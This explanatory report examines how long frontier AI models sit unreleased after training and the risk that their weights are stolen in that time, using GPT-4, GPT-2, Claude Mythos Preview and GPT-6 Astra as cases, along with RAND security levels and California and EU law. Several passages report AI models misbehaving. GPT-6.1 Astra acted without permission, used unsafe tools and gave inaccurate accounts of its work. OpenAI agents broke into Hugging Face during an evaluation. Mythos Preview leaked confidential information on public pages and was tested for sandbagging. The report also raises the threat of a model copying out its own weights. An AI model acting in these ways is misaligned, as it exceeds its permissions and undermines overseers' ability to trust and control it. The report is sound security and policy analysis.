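# The time between finishing a frontier AI model and releasing it, and the risk of theft in that time

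## What happens between a training run and a launch

Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day, seldom release a model as soon as they finish it. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it launched the model in March 2023. In the months between, the model was stored on servers and no customer could use it, so a thief who copied its files would have had a model that no rival could buy. The pre-release window is the time from a stated finishing point to a stated release point. It can last days or many months, and the developer has to protect the files from theft throughout.

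*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each normally spend months inside the company before release. It doesn't give dates for each model, so the claim is only a starting point. Its account of the motive for theft is more useful. A country or firm that steals a model already on sale is still a few months behind the leader. To catch up, it would have to steal the internal model while it is new.

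### Weights and checkpoints

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, defined them as representing the model's knowledge. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them) can run the model without the developer. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. She called removing such a file from a company's network "non-trivial but possible".

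The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which helps the defender a little, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a few pages. But a thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By August 2025 Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, so the saving to a thief has grown. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in RAND's study, a token being a word or part of one. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only the architecture and chips to run the model on. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that it may be possible to work out from them.

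A model's weights change throughout training. The training software saves copies of them, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that the company doesn't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A checkpoint from late in the run is a working model nearly as capable as the final one, so a thief need not wait for training to finish.

### The stages in order

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The developer saves a growing series of checkpoints to disk. The engineers who run the job can access them, as can the people who administer the storage and, if the developer rents its data centre, possibly some of the data centre owner's staff. A model at this stage continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant, but that is weak protection. Toner points out that a thief can modify a stolen model and build on it, and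 a competent buyer could carry out the remaining stages alone.

During post-training the developer makes the model useful and shapes its behaviour, using reinforcement learning and other methods. This produces several versions of the model, so there are more files worth stealing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on company security, lists several kinds that developers keep for their own use. "Helpful-only" versions, which staff use in safety evaluations, lack the trained-in refusals of the public product, and this makes them more useful to a thief. "Model organisms" are deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Other versions are more permissive in fields such as cyber defence. According to the essay, some of these derivatives may never be evaluated, so nobody may have decided how closely to guard them. Less secure extra copies of sensitive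 data are one of the 38 routes to the weights that RAND catalogued, and a copy forgotten on a research cluster is as useful to a thief as the release candidate, the checkpoint that the company means to launch. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on data-centre protection, said that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

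In internal deployment, the developer loads the weights onto servers that answer requests from its own staff and automated systems. Many more people can then use the model, but they don't need to be able to copy it. RAND stresses that most uses do not require reading the full weights, so a developer can place an interface between users and the weights that returns only answers. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have authority to bypass that interface. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number is cut to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size was unnecessary or unworkable.

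Evaluation means testing a release candidate for dangerous abilities and for faults. In practice it overlaps with post-training and internal use. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, which evaluates models for developers, urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. This suggests that some were not already doing so. Governments also take part. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Warner, describes a voluntary federal review of frontier models before release, set up under Executive Order 14409. An outside evaluator can do a good deal through an interface. For more sensitive checks, Toner suggests that an auditor work on the developer's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Neither arrangement requires a copy of the weights to leave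 the company.

A limited release gives access to chosen partners or customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.4 Cyber, offered to vetted defenders. The weights then run on servers that can be reached from outside the company, and partners hold login credentials. In some deals the customer runs the model on its own premises. RAND reasonably counts that as a separate environment to defend, since the customer receives a copy of the weights.

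At general availability, any customer can send requests to the model. If the model is closed, its weights stay secret after launch, and a thief can still take them for as long as the company stores them. But the company no longer has exclusive use of the model's abilities, because a rival can now pay for them. Only publishing the weights removes the reason to steal them, since, as RAND observes, there is no value in guarding one copy of a public file.

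### Copying compared with misuse

When people misuse a model through a public interface, the developer can log or refuse their requests, close their accounts, or withdraw the model. METR points out in a footnote that a company can end the risk from malicious customers by taking the model off its public interface, and the risk from internal use by ending that use. But once the weights exist, they can be stolen even if the company trains no further and deploys nothing, so the risk of theft is already present before release. After a theft, the developer can't stop the thief from running the model by deleting its own copies.

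The thief's copy will also run without supervision, and a thief has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said that when a model's weights are public, people who run it on their own machines are harder to monitor than people who use it through a company's interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that stolen closed weights pose similar risks to openly published ones, except that stolen weights might come with none of the mitigations.

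RAND reported in 2024 that the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are consistent if leaks and thefts are counted separately, and the later report does list "theft or leakage" as two routes. Neither finding covers any thefts that have gone undetected or undisclosed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

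Press coverage of "model theft" is often about distillation rather than stolen weights. In distillation, one developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Toner recounts Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges of this kind. In September 2026 three US agencies warned about six China-based companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation can do harm because it transfers capabilities without the safeguards, as Meserole (2026) testified for an association of large developers in *The AI Security Landscape*. But Toner is clear that it cannot copy a whole model. It speeds up or replaces some steps in building another one. It also requires a large supply of answers, so it is largely unusable against a model that no outsider can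 query. A foreign rival who wants that model has to try to steal the weights.

A rival could also try to steal a model's design and training methods, which are much smaller than its weights and more widely scattered. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some of them can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The intruder in the 2023 OpenAI breach that Toner describes took secrets of this kind but no weights, which is a reason to check what was taken before counting a report of "stolen AI" as evidence about weights.

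### Who might steal weights, and how good the defences are

Criminal groups could sell a stolen model or hold the developer to ransom. Insiders already have access, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. In January 2026, Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking large volumes of confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while working at Google. Rival firms could save years of work by stealing a model. States have the strongest means, and those facing US limits on chip exports have an added motive because they lack the hardware to train such a model themselves. Thiergart and *Closing the AI Security Gap* both add that the model itself might copy its weights out of the company's systems, a threat that older security plans did not consider.

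RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. SL1 should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that top countries can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority, and RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" thwart most of them. The levels are based on interviews, workshops and past attacks, not on measured rates of break-in. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice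 against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

In 2024 RAND held that no one could yet reach SL5. There is little evidence of the levels developers have reached since then, and most of it is outsiders' estimates. Delaney and Acharya quote one developer, Google, which described its security as "aligned with RAND SL2" in a document published with Gemini 2.5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some well below the rest. She gave her own estimate because the companies do not publish this information. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only listed programs to run on its machines, and with progress towards another, a cap on outgoing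 data. Anthropic enforces that cap in its network, but SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

These estimates agree and show slow improvement, but neither Thiergart nor the 2026 essay relies on an independent audit. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) gives some reason for caution about the higher estimate, because it sets out 262 controls for organisations that have not yet reached SL3 and could put them in place within six to twelve months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that security varies across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments on it. Even if the leading companies are at SL3, that level by definition does not protect against a capable intelligence service. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 study, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5.

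Legislators have been asking for better information. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine companies, among other things, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Representative Ro Khanna asked five companies at the end of September for data on every known attempt to reach their weights. Without such data, outsiders have to estimate the hazard rate (the chance of theft per unit of time) from what is known about the developers' conduct.

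The record of what developers do between training and launch can help answer two questions. The first is how long this period lasts, which depends on what a developer means by "finished" and "released". The second is whether safety testing makes theft more likely, either by delaying the release of a valuable model or by giving more people access to it.

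## When a model counts as finished

The pre-release window starts when a developer finishes its model, which could reasonably mean any of four events: the end of pre-training, the first post-trained version that people can use, the first internal deployment, or the choice of a release candidate. For GPT-4, the earliest and latest of these may be seven months apart, and a thief would have got something different at each. OpenAI and its staff have described those months in some detail, though not always consistently.

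### What a thief would have got from GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, that it had been testing and improving GPT-4 "since it finished training in August of 2022". The phrase is ambiguous because the same document describes two stages of training, first pre-training on next-word prediction and then fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples and human ratings. Only pre-training, which produces what developers call a base model, can have ended in August, because OpenAI says on its product page that it used feedback from ChatGPT users to improve GPT-4, and ChatGPT did not come out until late November. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, also reports that OpenAI fine-tuned the model for about six months after pre-training. His source was Ryan Lowe, who co-led the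 company's alignment team.

A thief who took the base model in August would have had most of GPT-4's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) finds that the base model and the post-trained one did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company's main post-training method, lowers exam scores unless staff work to prevent it. But the base model needed carefully written prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions", and OpenAI's outside experts struggled to test it. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, it was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came only after post-training. A thief might not have needed much data to get the same improvement. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO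 Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that RLHF works with "remarkably little data", though he adds that the science of it is less mature.

The first usable post-trained version came soon afterwards. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI made its first fine-tuned GPT-4s with the methods it already used for models that follow instructions. These versions excited staff and sometimes gave amazing answers, but they also invented facts and produced "pretty unhinged outputs". The system card analyses a version of this kind, GPT-4-early, to show the model's risks with minimal safety measures. OpenAI found increased risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods. GPT-4-early would have been more convenient for a thief with harmful aims than the version that went on sale, because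 it needed no prompt engineering and had fewer safeguards to remove. OpenAI has not dated GPT-4-early, but Altman says the company finished the model "last summer" and immediately began giving it to outside testers, which suggests August or September 2022.

The start of internal deployment is harder to date. OpenAI said at launch that it had been using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but did not say since when. Some internal use must have begun during post-training, since Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI had GPT-4 generate simulated conversations and then trained GPT-4 on them. A thief at this stage would get much the same weights as before, but the weights are now on machines set up to run them, along with the software that does so. Someone who broke into those machines might take both, and so would not need to work out the architecture.

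The release candidate was the version the system card calls GPT-4-launch. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on it on 10 March 2023, four days before launch, after testing several similar versions. It was more reliable than any version a thief could have taken in August. On OpenAI's internal tests, it scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding invented facts in open-ended answers, and 29 points above it when the model had to keep to a supplied text. It also refused more harmful requests, though someone with the weights could train it to stop refusing. However, a thief who took this version would have had it for only a few days before OpenAI began selling access to it.

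| Starting point | Date for GPT-4 | Basis for the date | Time to launch on 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | August 2022 | Month published by the developer; stage inferred | 6½ to 7½ months |
| First usable post-trained version | Probably August or September 2022 | Inferred from interviews with staff | About 5½ to 7½ months |
| First internal deployment | Unknown | Developer confirmed the use but gave no date | Unknown |
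| Choice of release candidate | By 10 March 2023 | Inferred from a published test date | At least 4 days |

### Six months or eight

People often describe GPT-4's window by the number of months OpenAI said it spent on safety work, but OpenAI gave more than one number. In the system card included in the first edition of the technical report, dated 15 March 2023, OpenAI reported spending "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. In a later edition of the card, OpenAI changed "eight" to "six" and added a footnote: "We began certain safety workstreams even earlier such as safety testing of earlier checkpoints."

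OpenAI also gave the shorter figure in its launch post of 14 March, writing that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4" using lessons from its adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives "more than 6 months", counted from the end of training.

The model launched on 14 March 2023, 225 days (about seven and a half months) after 1 August 2022 and 195 days (about six and a half months) after 31 August. Eight months before launch was mid-July, when, by OpenAI's own account, the model was still in training. Six months before launch was mid-September, after the company "began recruiting external experts" in August, according to its system card. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI dates work on the model and the launch plan to "early August", a little over seven months before launch.

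The eight-month figure could be that period rounded up. It could also include tests on checkpoints from before August, which would fit the footnote, but the footnote has no dates. Either way, six and eight months are estimates of how long people spent on a kind of work, not of the interval between two events, so neither should be treated as such an interval when comparing windows.

### Whether OpenAI held back a finished model

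The months between August and March have become a standard example in arguments about safety testing. Some people think OpenAI had a product ready and kept it off the market for half a year to make it safe. Others think OpenAI was still turning the base model into a product, and that the safety work happened alongside without delaying the launch much. If the first account is right, safety testing added months to the time in which the unreleased model could be stolen, but under the second, most of those months would have passed anyway.

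OpenAI's own statements mostly support the first account. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it feared launches could push rivals into a race with lower safety standards, and that this was "one of the reasons" for the months of work. It also asked expert forecasters how changes to the launch would affect that race. They predicted that delaying another six months would slow it, so the company did at least consider delay for its own sake. Altman told Fridman, in the transcript from The Singju Post, that he understood why people wanted GPT-4 right away but was happy to have taken the time to test it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told Kahn that OpenAI released the model after judging its safeguards effective enough, which implies that it would have waited longer otherwise.

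Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine Bing to a limited public preview on 7 February 2023, and confirmed on the day GPT-4 launched that Bing had been running an early version of the model. So Microsoft considered some form of GPT-4 fit for the public five weeks before OpenAI sold it under its own name. But that version was still rough. Users got hostile and erratic replies from it, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited the length of conversations.

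The second account is based on how OpenAI's researchers described their work. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions were "clearly not quite ready for prime time". OpenAI had been developing instruction-following models and chat models separately, and eventually mixed their training data to get the strengths of both. Lowe said the six months of fine-tuning made the model safer and easier to use. Some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users, so OpenAI can't have completed that work before December.

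The two aims are hard to separate because the same training process taught GPT-4 to be helpful and to refuse some requests. As OpenAI describes it, people first wrote examples of good answers, and the company fine-tuned the model to imitate them. People then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an answer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-4 to score well with the reward model. For some prompts, it added a second reward from a copy of GPT-4 that checked answers against a written rubric, for example on whether the model had properly refused a request for illicit advice. Altman similarly said in the interview that the work to make GPT-4 safer "looks very similar to all the other work" of making a model useful.

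The second account is better supported, at least for the rest of 2022. Schulman and Lowe describe particular faults and the training that reduced them, while OpenAI's statements about safety mostly give a total number of months. The company also had an interest in presenting ordinary product work as caution. But "ready" is not a fixed standard. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November even though that model also invented facts, so the company could perhaps have released a rough GPT-4 that autumn if it had cared less about the risks. OpenAI has not published the date it would have launched without the safety work, so the delay due to that work alone can't be calculated. It may have been a few weeks or a few months, but it was almost certainly less than the whole period from August to March.

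### Why one finishing date no longer describes a model

A base model can yield many finished models. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it told developers that the name "gpt-4" would point to newer versions over time, and that they could keep using the original until June as "gpt-4-0314", named after the launch date. In his interview with Schulman, Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 was about a hundred points above the original on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training. OpenAI kept improving the model long after August 2022, and each new version had its own release candidate and its own window, which could be very short.

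Schulman also expected developers to put more computing power into post-training, which at the time took a small share. This affects which date matters for theft. In 2022, GPT-4's base model already had nearly all of the final model's measured exam ability, so it was reasonable to treat the end of pre-training as the date the weights became worth stealing. If much of a model's ability comes from later reinforcement learning, a thief who takes the weights at the end of pre-training gets a less capable model, and the weights keep gaining value for months afterwards.

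Several versions may also exist at once. In early 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4-early, a series of later versions with more safety training, a version that could handle longer texts, and one that accepted images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* says that training of the image version also finished in 2022, but at the March launch image input was still a research preview with one outside partner. The text and image versions therefore had different windows, even though they finished training in the same year. It also matters which version was tested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, worked with several versions but never had the final one. According to OpenAI, the final version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the limits ARC had found. Outsiders did test GPT-4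 before release, but not necessarily the release candidate.

Training and testing also overlap, and did even for GPT-4. OpenAI built automatic tests for harmful content partly to compare checkpoints during training. Outside experts found faults in early versions, and OpenAI collected new training data to correct them, such as examples of refusing to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. It then tested the result and repeated the process. A developer that works this way has no date on which training stops and testing begins. More recently, OpenAI paused part of GPT-6 Astra's training only weeks before launching the model in September 2026.

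### How to state a window's length

Any figure for the time between finishing a model and releasing it should come with the start and end events, their dates, and whether each date was published or inferred. If the developer published only a month, the figure should be a range. For example, GPT-4's published dates are August 2022, which is inferred to be the end of pre-training, and 14 March 2023, the public launch. The time between them is 195 to 225 days, or 160 to 190 days if the Bing preview counts as the release.

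The right starting point for measuring the time to release depends on the question. For theft, it should be the end of pre-training, or the first usable version if post-training supplied much of the model's ability, because the weights are worth stealing from then on. For how long a developer held back a model it had stopped changing, the release candidate is a better starting point. Measuring from the release candidate gives only a lower limit on the delay caused by testing, because it leaves out earlier tests that led to more training. If a developer has said only that a model "finished training", the record should keep those words, and the resulting interval should not be compared with one that starts from a release candidate.

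## When a model counts as released

Defining a pre-release window also requires an end point, but companies use the word "release" for several different events. A developer may let a few chosen partners use a model, sell access to anyone, or publish the weights for download. Or it may never release the model, and instead shelve it, switch it off, or keep it for its own staff. These outcomes affect who can use the model much more than they affect whether a thief can still take the weights.

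| Outcome | Who can use the model | Do the weights still need protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release | The developer and chosen partners or customers | Yes, and in more places if a partner holds a copy |
| General availability | Any ordinary customer | Yes, though a thief gains less because rivals can buy access |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, for the published version |
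| Internal use only | The developer's staff and systems | Yes |
| Shelved before launch | The developer, if it wishes | Yes |
| Deactivated | Nobody, while the model stays off | Yes, for as long as any copy exists |
| Deleted | Nobody | No, unless someone has already taken a copy |

Only publishing or deleting a model's files ends the risk of theft, and only for those files. A developer that publishes its finished model may still hold a helpful-only version that is worth stealing. To end the risk by deletion, a developer has to delete every checkpoint, backup and research copy.

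Withdrawing an old model from sale doesn't end the risk of theft either. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This lets researchers go back to old models, but Anthropic has to guard the files indefinitely. The harm a theft could do should shrink as better models come out and equally good ones become free to download.

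### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools where a model can act with little supervision. This time it kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

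A team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding agents and looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to copy out model weights or steal root cryptographic keys, the master secrets that other protections depend on, but it refused even under pressure. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and Anthropic opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026.

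Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check". The team did too little testing on long tasks, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. In very rare cases, for instance, the model shared confidential information with staff by putting it on web pages that outsiders could also open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent and added technical blocks. Still, internal deployment created a new way for company secrets to leak, which is a reason to record its date separately from the release date. OpenAI now has a similar check. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, along with encryption of checkpoints.

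In testing, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided that making the model generally available would help attackers too much. On 7 April it announced a limited release to organisations that maintain important software, which may use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to hold the model back.

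The time from first internal use to limited release is therefore 42 days. If the end point is general availability, the window has no end, because Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, followed on 9 June, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Those 105 days are not a window for either model, because Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model.

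The 42 days could be counted differently at both ends. The system card mentions undated small-scale pilot use by outside partners and tests by external groups, including government organisations, so some outsiders had used the model before the announcement. The review took a day, so a usable version existed by 23 February at the latest, and the late checkpoints from training are older still. Anthropic has not published the date when pre-training ended. For assessing the risk of theft, this means that valuable weights existed for at least 42 days before the limited release.

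Anthropic's own wording also varies within the one document. Anthropic describes its decision "to release the model to a small number of partners", but in a footnote explaining a changed heading it writes that "the model has not been released". The two statements are consistent if the first refers to limited release and the second to general availability, but a researcher who used only one of them could record the model as either released or unreleased, depending on which they chose.

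The limited release did little to reduce the incentive to steal the weights, because ordinary rivals still couldn't buy access. Anthropic also had to control who used the partners' access, and some people got unauthorised access to the model. The incentive probably weakened after June, when a newer model existed, but the weights needed the same protection as before.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages. When it announced the model on 14 February 2019, it had trained four sizes but published the weights of only the smallest, which had about 124 million parameters (another word for weights). It said it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

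The largest version of GPT-2 came out 264 days after the February announcement. That is a minimum for its pre-release window, since training had ended before February. The smallest version was public from the day of the announcement, so there was no reason to steal it while the larger ones were still secret. The four versions had different windows, so no single figure applies to all of GPT-2.

Anthropic gave more people access to one model, while OpenAI published successively larger versions of GPT-2. Anthropic can end its partners' access if something goes wrong, but OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it, so it paused between stages to look for misuse. Publishing each version also permanently ended the risk of its theft. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

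A model is also less worth stealing once someone else publishes a similar one. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replication they had trained from scratch. Anyone who wanted a model of that kind could then download theirs, and would have gained little by breaking into OpenAI. Training a frontier model now costs far too much for two people to do the same, but a large rival that publishes a model of similar ability has the same effect.

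### Models that never went on sale

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but then decided against it, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions.

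OpenAI reportedly kept the model's base for further training. A shelved model like this is still worth stealing, both as a working system and as a starting point for a better one. The faults that made it unfit for sale would matter less to a thief, who could remove them with more training or put up with them.

OpenAI announced a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update. The new model went into ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If OpenAI built it on the base it had kept, that base reached customers in November, and its window closed after a delay of some weeks. The window for the release candidate has no end, because GPT-6.1 Astra was never released.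 A record should list the two windows separately and should not give November as the release date of GPT-6.1.

Another OpenAI model has no public name. OpenAI reportedly deactivated this internal model after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills in July 2026. The weights of a deactivated model can remain in storage, and a company investigating such an incident has a good reason to keep them, because its researchers can't reproduce the behaviour without the model. A record should therefore not list a deactivated model as deleted unless the developer says that it destroyed the files.

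In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Outsiders could read the manuscripts but couldn't query the model, so rivals had very little material for distillation. The manuscripts also show those rivals what the weights can do.

Developers may have other internal models that nobody outside has heard of. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), OpenAI calls the model "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. That wording leaves open the possibility that an earlier model met the threshold and stayed inside the company.

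If a model is still unreleased, the time between finishing and releasing it can only be given as a minimum, such as "at least 60 days as of a given date". The record should still include such models. Those that stay inside a company longest are the most likely to be missing from a list of launches, so an average based only on launched models will probably be too short.

### What California counts as deployment

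A developer's legal duties depend on how the law defines release. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, contains the text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

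SB 53 defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party for use", or for modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. The definition does not specify how many people must have access or whether they must pay.

Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview by 7 April, assuming the model is over the computing threshold. Its partners received the model to find and fix software flaws, which is use rather than evaluation. The external testers probably fall within the exception. The undated pilot is harder to classify because a partner who tries a model on real work may be both using and evaluating it. Whether it counts as deployment depends on which purpose was primary. Internal use from 24 February was not deployment, since no third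 party was involved.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report must state the model's "release date", which the law does not define. If a model has a limited release before general availability, the developer could defend either date. Researchers who rely on these reports should check which event the date refers to.

SB 53 also applies to models that nobody outside the developer has used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". They must review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment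 of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The law doesn't define "unreleased" either. It could mean the weights of a model that the developer has not yet deployed, in which case this duty would lapse at launch. It could also mean weights that the developer has not published, in which case the duty would cover a closed model for as long as the files exist. The second reading makes more sense as security policy, since a closed model's weights still need guarding after launch, but the first is closer to how people usually talk about unreleased models.

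SB 53's rules on reporting theft are narrower than its rules on preventing it. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that found a foreign intelligence service had copied an unreleased model would not have to report the theft under that provision until somebody was hurt. So even if every developer complied fully with SB 53, the reports would not give a complete count of thefts.

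### What the EU counts as placing on the market

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". A free model can qualify. The Act's introductory text lists APIs, downloads and physical copies as possible means of supply.

A model can meet this test before it is open to everyone, as GPT-6 Astra shows. The AI Office's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* says that every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 3 September 2026 as the date of placement on the market. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model went to "a limited set of organizations" that day and that other customers would get it over the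 following days. OpenAI thus used the start of the rollout, rather than general availability, as the legal date.

The EU's AI Act, unlike SB 53, also takes into account where the customers are. A developer that supplied a model only to partners outside the EU would not have placed it on the EU market, however many partners there were, so the same model could count as deployed in California but unreleased in the EU. Mythos Preview raised this question in April. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, pointed out that the Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use an AI system's output. CMS found it unclear whether this would include a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there.

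The Act generally leaves out research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its introductory text also excludes a developer's purely internal use of its own model, if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that only writes mathematics papers for its developer might qualify, but one that writes the code of a commercial product might not. One duty can begin before training ends, because a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations.

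Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't say when the protection may stop. OpenAI says it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter requires signatories to protect a model throughout its life until they either make its parameters publicly available for download or securely delete them. A limited release or a commercial launch does not end this duty. The chapter exempts a model that is less capable than one already free to download, because a thief would have no reason to take the weaker model.

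## How long the window has lasted, 2019 to 2026

Few developers publish both a finishing date and a release date for the same model. For most models, the best available starting point is the earliest date a usable version is known to have existed, such as the day an external tester first received a checkpoint. The weights must have existed before then, so most of the lengths in the table below are minimums. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, says that "weeks or months" often pass between the end of training and a public announcement. The lengths in the table are consistent with that range but don't narrow it much.

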